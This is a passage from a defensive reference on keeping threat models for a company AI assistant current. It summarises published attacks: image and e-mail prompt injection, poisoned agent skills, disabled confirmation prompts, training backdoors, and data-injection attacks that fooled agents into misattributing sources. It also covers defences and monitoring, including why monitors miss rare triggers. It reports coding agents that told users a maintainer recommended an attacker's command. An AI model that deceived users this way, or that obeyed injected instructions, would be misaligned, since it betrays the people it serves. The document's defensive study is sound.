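The team adds InkJect because an outsider could already try it and the existing check has a known weakness. The team might record its reason as "Any sender can deliver the image, and OCR alone may not detect the text." The report gives no success rate, so the team runs its own test. It puts a harmless instruction in nearly white letters on a sample invoice and tries it repeatedly, with and without a program that increases the contrast before OCR. It also tests a distorted version.

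The pretraining paper describes something that could do more damage, because a backdoor in the model might affect every employee. But the threat model already says that the model may contain a backdoor and that employees must approve outgoing e-mail. The paper gives the team no further action to take now. The written reason could name three developments that would reopen the question:

- Researchers get a similar attack to survive normal post-training with only a few hundred documents.
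- Somebody finds such documents in a commercial supplier's training data.
- The company lets the assistant run commands.

In its triage, the team ranks the news report on InkJect above the pretraining paper because the InkJect attacker needs far less access and the team can test a specific improvement. Ranking by published success rates would have put the pretraining paper first, because the InkJect report gives no rate.

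A team can also reject an item for a reason that later stops being true. It might reject AudioHijack, the attack hidden in sound recordings, because the company has turned off voice input. If someone later asks to turn voice input on, a search of the triage log for "voice" would find the paper.

### From published cases to catalogued techniques

In February 2026, MITRE showed how quickly a public catalogue can respond. MITRE (2026) investigated four cases involving OpenClaw and published its report on 9 February. MITRE gives these dates for the cases:

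- **25 January:** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read stored credentials and, by typing requests into the chat, gain full control of the container (an isolated environment) in which the agent ran.
- **26 January:** Researchers published a poisoned "skill", an add-on for the agent, in a public registry. They exploited flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
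- **1 February:** A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, turn off its requests for confirmation, and take over the computer.
- **3 February:** The security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make the agent run a script. The script planted instructions in the agent's future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands.

The report came out 15 days after the first case and 6 days after the last. It broke the attacks into steps and identified seven new techniques. It linked most of the techniques used in the attacks to mitigations, but for three techniques, including changing an agent's configuration, it listed the mitigations as still under investigation.

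*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) maps the attacks in four cases to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Common ones included prompt injection and misuse of the agent's tools. A defence at such a point could block several attacks, but four cases are a small sample. All four came from researchers, so they show which routes work on OpenClaw but provide little evidence of which ones criminals prefer.

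The company's team could use the report even if it doesn't run OpenClaw. For example, MITRE found that the agent stored web content, users' commands and add-on output in the same memory, with no record of how far to trust each one and no expiry date. The team could check the company's own assistant for the same problem. This comparison is worth making even though MITRE calls the new techniques "unique to OpenClaw".

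OpenClaw also has a public threat model, *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), a draft dated 4 February and built from data-flow diagrams and ATLAS. OpenClaw invites outsiders to report threats, propose attack chains and suggest mitigations. If a supplier publishes a document like this, its customers can follow the changes as another source of attack research.

MITRE calls this kind of publication a rapid response report. The OpenClaw investigation suggests that a catalogue can sometimes document attacks almost as quickly as the original research does. Most attacks won't get one, because MITRE reserves these reports for major events. Smaller attacks may reach ATLAS through its monthly releases, or through its incident-sharing database if somebody reports them.

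### Playbooks that turn a technique into a test

A catalogue entry explains an attack, but a team still has to test whether the attack works on its own system. MITRE's Secure AI project, a collaboration with companies, has started writing emulation playbooks for this. Each playbook scripts the steps for imitating an attack in a controlled environment, so that different people can run the same test.

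Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that the first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The project's supporting code is written for Ansible, a tool that sets up and configures computers automatically, and lets a team change the model. When a supplier replaces a model, the team can run the same attack on both versions in the same set-up and attribute any difference in the results to the model.

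The playbooks were at an early stage. At the time of the announcement, the project planned to release the code on GitHub and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's software for simulating attacks, but had done neither. Cunningham and Dotter named only one scenario, prompt injection against a chatbot, so a team may have to write its own playbooks for the attacks in this reference that go beyond text injection. The test with the invented supplier's bank details would be a good start. Each playbook should record the starting documents, the settings, the number of runs and what counts as success, so that results from different people can be compared.

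### What language models can add

With so much to read, a team might ask a language model to update the threat model. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposed a tool for this, developed with an industry partner. The tool would retrieve design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models, then have a language model write a new threat model and check its quality. If monitoring detected a new component in the system, the tool would regenerate the threat model for people to review.

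The 2025 paper presents a plan, with very little evidence that it works. In an early trial, the researchers described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and requested a threat model. The output included questions about whether to cover the whole system or one component, and whether to use OWASP's list or ATLAS. The paper doesn't report how many threats the model found or missed. The researchers planned to develop quality measures and compare the tool with their partner's usual method, but they do not seem to have published such an evaluation since.

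*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that reads an application's source code, lists threats, and breaks each one into attack steps. For seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models, with some expert review, scored the threats, attack steps and mitigations between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

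It did much worse at matching attack steps to catalogued techniques, where the panel considered only 29% of the matches defensible. The system used a small text-matching model for this step. When the researchers instead gave the whole job to the main language model in a single request, the figure rose to 63%, but more than a third of the labels would still be wrong. A wrong label looks as official as a correct one and can send a team to the wrong mitigation.

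Smaller models can also invent categories. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight fairly small open models on sorting six threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's categories. Some answers contained labels that don't exist in STRIDE, or explanations that contradicted the label. Models also failed to report when they couldn't classify a threat. Extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not consistently help. The study didn't include the leading commercial models, which may do much better.

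When a language model extracts attacks from papers, the attacks it misses are harder to notice than any it invents. Iyer and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro for this task, and an expert checked 13 of the papers by hand. All 76 attacks that the model had extracted were real, but it had missed 9 others. All nine were lesser-known attacks, including PoisonedRAG, the attack on document stores. The papers described them in as much detail as the famous ones, but the researchers think the model overlooked them because it had seen less about them in training. A team that uses a model to find unfamiliar attacks is therefore using it for the kind of attack it is most likely to miss.

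A tool can also inherit gaps from its sources. The ThreMoLIA paper appeared in April 2025 but described the older edition of OWASP's list, which had no entry for attacks on vector databases. OWASP had added one five months earlier. A tool that retrieves a company's previous threat models could have the same problem on a larger scale. If an old model lists only staff as able to write to the document store, the tool may repeat this as fact. MITRE is planning an AI agent that draws on the ATLAS catalogue. This should help with outdated lists, but the agent could still miss attacks that aren't in ATLAS.

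ThreatForest can miss threats for a different reason. Its checks require every threat to refer to a component that the system found in the code. This prevents some invented threats, but it also leaves out threats to any component missing from the code. If another department's program copies support tickets into the company's document store, and that program's code is kept elsewhere, ThreatForest might never list a poisoned ticket as a threat. The system pauses so that an expert can correct its description of the application and add missing threats, but the expert can only add this one if they know about the tickets.

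*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to threat research in general, combining language models with reference databases and feedback from human experts. For the company's team, a model could safely suggest attacks for cells in its grid of entry points and attack classes. The team shouldn't let the model mark a cell as empty, because failing to find an attack is poor evidence that none exists. A ThreMoLIA-style tool also needs its own threat model, because it reads documents from a store, and anyone who can edit those documents could plant a false claim that a defence is already in place.

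### Dramatic papers and ordinary failures

A team can follow the research closely and still work on the wrong problems. Researchers get credit for new attacks, so they have little reason to publish a paper about a company that gave its assistant too many permissions. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined studies cited in surveys of the field and found that attack papers have outnumbered defence papers since about 2016. A team that just reads the newest papers will therefore see more attacks than defences.

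The number of papers on an attack is also a poor measure of the risk to a given company. In Iyer and colleagues' collection, 84% of the attack mentions they mapped are about bypassing a model's safety training, usually to make it produce harmful text. That is a serious problem for a public chatbot, but the company assistant is used by employees, who could find most such text elsewhere. The company therefore has more to fear from an outsider who makes the assistant send a confidential document.

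Attacks that waste a system's resources get little attention. One that Iyer and colleagues cite made models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still giving correct answers. A test that checks only the answers would miss that attack, though the company would notice it on its bill. None of the six public benchmarks they examined tests for this kind of attack.

Practitioners seem to be paying more attention to ordinary failures. ReversingLabs reported that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. OWASP's round-up for the second quarter of 2026 also described how AI tools turned ordinary inputs or delegated access into security problems, and advised limiting what tools can do and which credentials they hold. In the first OpenClaw case, the researcher started from control panels left open to the internet, which their owners could have prevented without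 reading any research on language models.

A team should still read the papers, since a team that defended only against common failures would never have considered a poisoned document store in 2024. But it can limit the time it spends on them. The company's team could begin each weekly session by reviewing the assistant's permissions and the fixes the team has already agreed to make. If the assistant can still read every mailbox but needs only that of the employee using it, the team should remove the extra access before reading another paper on pretraining.

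## Can a system be built so that a missed attack does less harm?

However closely a team follows research, attackers will sometimes learn of an attack first. Some security researchers therefore argue that designers should assume someone will eventually make the model act against its users' interests, and should limit in advance what it can do when that happens, instead of depending on recognising attacks.

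According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's 2026 list advises teams to assume that attackers will eventually use prompt injection to get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. It also recommends giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions in each. For example, if the company assistant's e-mail tool could write only to colleagues and existing customers, an attacker who took control of the model could do less than with a tool that e-mails anybody.

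*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that separating commands from data, not better detection, solved SQL injection. It also cites a study of twelve published defences that train the model or filter its input. The original attack success rates reported for most of them were near zero, but attackers who knew how each defence worked beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models resist attacks better, but testers can only test for attacks they have thought of.

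### Separating outside text from decisions

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft design called FIDES. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces takes the more cautious label. If any input is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read every input may read the result:

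{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against the team's rules, which the model can't override. One rule might be that untrusted data must not influence the choice of tool or recipient. Another might be that information can go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to summarise her three latest e-mails and send the summary to her manager. With FIDES, this would take four steps.

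1. The main model, which has seen only her request, calls the mail tool.
2. The system stores the text of the e-mails in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the e-mails and writes a summary, which goes into another variable.
4. The main model asks to send that variable to the manager. The program checks the labels and inserts the summary.

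If one of the e-mails contains an instruction to forward confidential files, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send anything. When the next step depends on what an e-mail says, the main model can give the second one a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone has requested a meeting. The attacker can then influence only that answer.

Costa and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. Adding the rules to the basic agent also stopped every injection, but made that agent much less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

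| Tasks | Basic agent | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding the data in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness, except in travel. The remaining loss may shrink as models improve, since a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. The security result needs more caution because the researchers knew in advance where the attacks would arrive. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to work out for itself which fields attackers could use.

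### Agents that work from screenshots

An agent that needs to see the screen to know where to click is harder to shield from outside content. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planning model writes a complete program before anything appears on screen, with branches for situations that might come up. A separate vision model then reads the screen and reports, for example, whether a cookie notice is showing. Its reports can select a branch but can't add one, so an instruction in an image can't introduce a new action, whether the attacker uses readable text, faint letters or altered pixels.

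The researchers tried this on 109 tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the separation. The version with the separation completed 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% in a single attempt. The higher rate applies in practice only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.

Attackers could still influence which branch the agent took. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so when the researchers disguised an advertisement as one, the agent clicked on it and was taken to the attacker's website. The researchers tried two extra checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and getting a second opinion from another model, but neither stopped every version of the attack.

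### When the plan has to change

Designs that fix a plan in advance do badly when the agent has to adapt. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to adapt its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require it, and put helpful instructions in the outside content, such as a request to log in before paying.

With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of these tasks without an attack, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL, the design that Foerster and colleagues adapted, stopped every attack but completed no tasks. DRIFT, which can revise its plan, completed 30.0% and let through 0.8% of attacks. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so these results may overstate how much the defences reduce task completion in a product that can ask. The company assistant also has an easier job than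 a shopping agent, because it can plan most document searches and e-mail summaries from the start.

### Testing the argument on the company assistant

Suppose the company adopts labels and rules like those in FIDES. The table shows how much they would help against each attack.

| Attack | What the limits prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An order in an e-mail, picture or recording | The order can't choose a tool or a recipient | A false or empty summary |
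| An order in a planted document | The same, if the system treats the document as untrusted | A false or empty answer |
| A planted note with a false account number | Almost nothing | An employee pays the attacker |
| A false memory | A remembered order can't cause an action, if the memory keeps its source's label | Slanted answers in later sessions |
| A backdoor in the model | Sending documents to people who may not read them | Misuse of permissions that the assistant needs |

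The limits work best against injected instructions, and the team doesn't need to know in advance whether those will come as text, an image or sound. The limits do little against a falsehood that an employee acts on, such as the Halden Freight note.

Narisetty and colleagues describe misleading text as an undefended channel that grows as people act on more of what agents write. The team could stop the assistant from using untrusted text in its answers, but then the assistant couldn't summarise an outside e-mail.

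FIDES assumes that the model is trustworthy, so it offers only partial protection from a backdoor. A trigger in an outside e-mail never reaches the main model, but an everyday phrase in an employee's request does, and if that phrase is the trigger, the system treats whatever the model then does as the employee's request. The rule about readers would still stop the model from sending confidential files to a stranger. But an assistant that writes to customers needs permission to do so, and a backdoored model could use that permission to send them false bank details.

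*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a design that assumes the main model may be fully cooperating with an attacker. The agent submits its actions as code, and a compiler checks the code before it runs. Only a local model, which the design trusts, may process classified content. This protects secrets better than trusting the main model would, but a permitted action can still be harmful.

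### Monitoring a running system

If some attacks will succeed, the company needs a way to notice them. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that teams should treat security failures as a normal part of operation and prepare to detect and investigate them. Before launch, testers can try only the attacks they think of, and a filter usually checks one input or action at a time. Neither can follow an attack that moves from an attachment into memory and then into an answer a week later.

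The researchers sort threats into 14 categories:

- **Manipulated content:** prompt injection, adversarial inputs, gradual manipulation of responses, and misinformation.
- **Poisoning after launch:** live data poisoning and live model poisoning.
- **Leaks and theft:** disclosure of sensitive data, disclosure between users or sessions, leakage of memorised training data, and theft of the model.
- **Other problems:** exhausted resources, removal of watermarks, drift in the model's behaviour, and misuse of the application.

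For each category, they list the routes an attack could take and what to record along the way. The company assistant would log which documents it fetched and where they came from, every change to memory, and which memories contributed to each answer. If an employee paid the wrong account, the team could trace the answer to the planted note and find everyone else who had received it. The team could then remove the note and warn those employees.

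This position paper reports no test of whether the scheme would catch attacks. The researchers acknowledge that legitimate instructions can look like malicious ones, so a sensitive monitor raises many false alarms. Using a language model to inspect content also slows the system down, so they suggest running fast, fixed checks first and using a model only for doubtful cases. A company that rents a closed model can log only its own inputs and tool calls.

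They also exclude attacks during training. Their category of live model poisoning covers someone altering or replacing a model after deployment. Signatures and checksums can detect such a change, but not a backdoor introduced during training.

A monitor can catch a backdoor only after its trigger appears. It might flag an e-mail to a new address or a tool call that doesn't fit the request. It would probably miss a harmful message that looked like ordinary work.

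Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when the events it looks for are rare. Suppose the assistant handles 200 requests a day, the trigger appears in one request out of 10,000, and the monitor catches 90% of the resulting actions but also flags 1% of ordinary requests. The trigger would appear about once every 50 days, and the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms in that time. Staff might well have stopped reading the alarms by then. A triggered action could also do its damage before anyone read the alarm, unless the system held the action for review. Investigators could still use the log afterwards to test the model again with the same input.

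### What limits and monitors assume

These defences make a list of attacks less important, but they still require a current threat model. Somebody has to decide which data to trust, and Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail at this step. If the company marked its document store as trusted and later began importing customers' tickets into it, the program would apply its rule correctly but on the false assumption that everything in the store can be trusted. They also note that FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

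FIDES also trusts users' messages and tool descriptions, so a pre-filled prompt or an altered tool description could get past it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly warns that planning before reading outside data doesn't protect an agent from an injection in the user's own prompt.

An attack from July 2026 exploits a less obvious assumption, that a model can tell which parts of its data come from a trusted source. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) put text in an untrusted field and formatted it like the surrounding data. The model could then mistake text in the body of one e-mail for a second e-mail from a trusted colleague. The agent continues the user's task but uses false information about who said what. Against several leading agent defences, injected instructions succeeded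 at most 0.7% of the time, while this attack succeeded up to 50%.

Choi and colleagues conclude that tracking where data came from can stop the attack, but only with detailed rules that are hard to write. Asking the user for approval did not reliably help. Three coding agents requested permission before running the attacker's command, but said that the project's maintainer had recommended it. The company's approval screen should therefore take the sender's name directly from the mail system, not from the assistant.

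Published tests may also overstate how well these designs work, because most used attacks that predate the defence. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells agent security, tried to correct for this when they tested Progent, which sets rules for each tool call. On a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to beat Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. However, they tried only one such attack, and Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

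Monitoring goes out of date too. Zhang and colleagues say that a collection of suspicious patterns needs continual additions, which again requires following new attacks. Monitoring logs may also contain customers' confidential data, so the threat model has to list them as a new asset.

### What ages slowly and what ages fast

Assets, permissions and harms usually change slowly. In five years the company will still want to protect its mailboxes and payments, and paying a criminal will still be harmful. Permissions can change overnight when somebody adds a tool, but the company decides whether to add it, so the team can insist on being told first. GTKlondike's advice on access controls has lasted much better than the 2023 list of attacks that came with it.

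Entry points and the resources attackers need change faster, often without the company doing anything. Estimates of likelihood depend on both, so they become outdated just as quickly.

The team could therefore start its threat model with the harms and list under each one the permissions that make it possible and the limits that contain it. Known attack routes would go in a separate section that the team updates more often. When Choi and colleagues' attack appeared, the company would have had to add a route, but "an employee pays a false account" would already have been listed as a harm. The team could then have checked straight away whether the rule about finance records still protected the payment.
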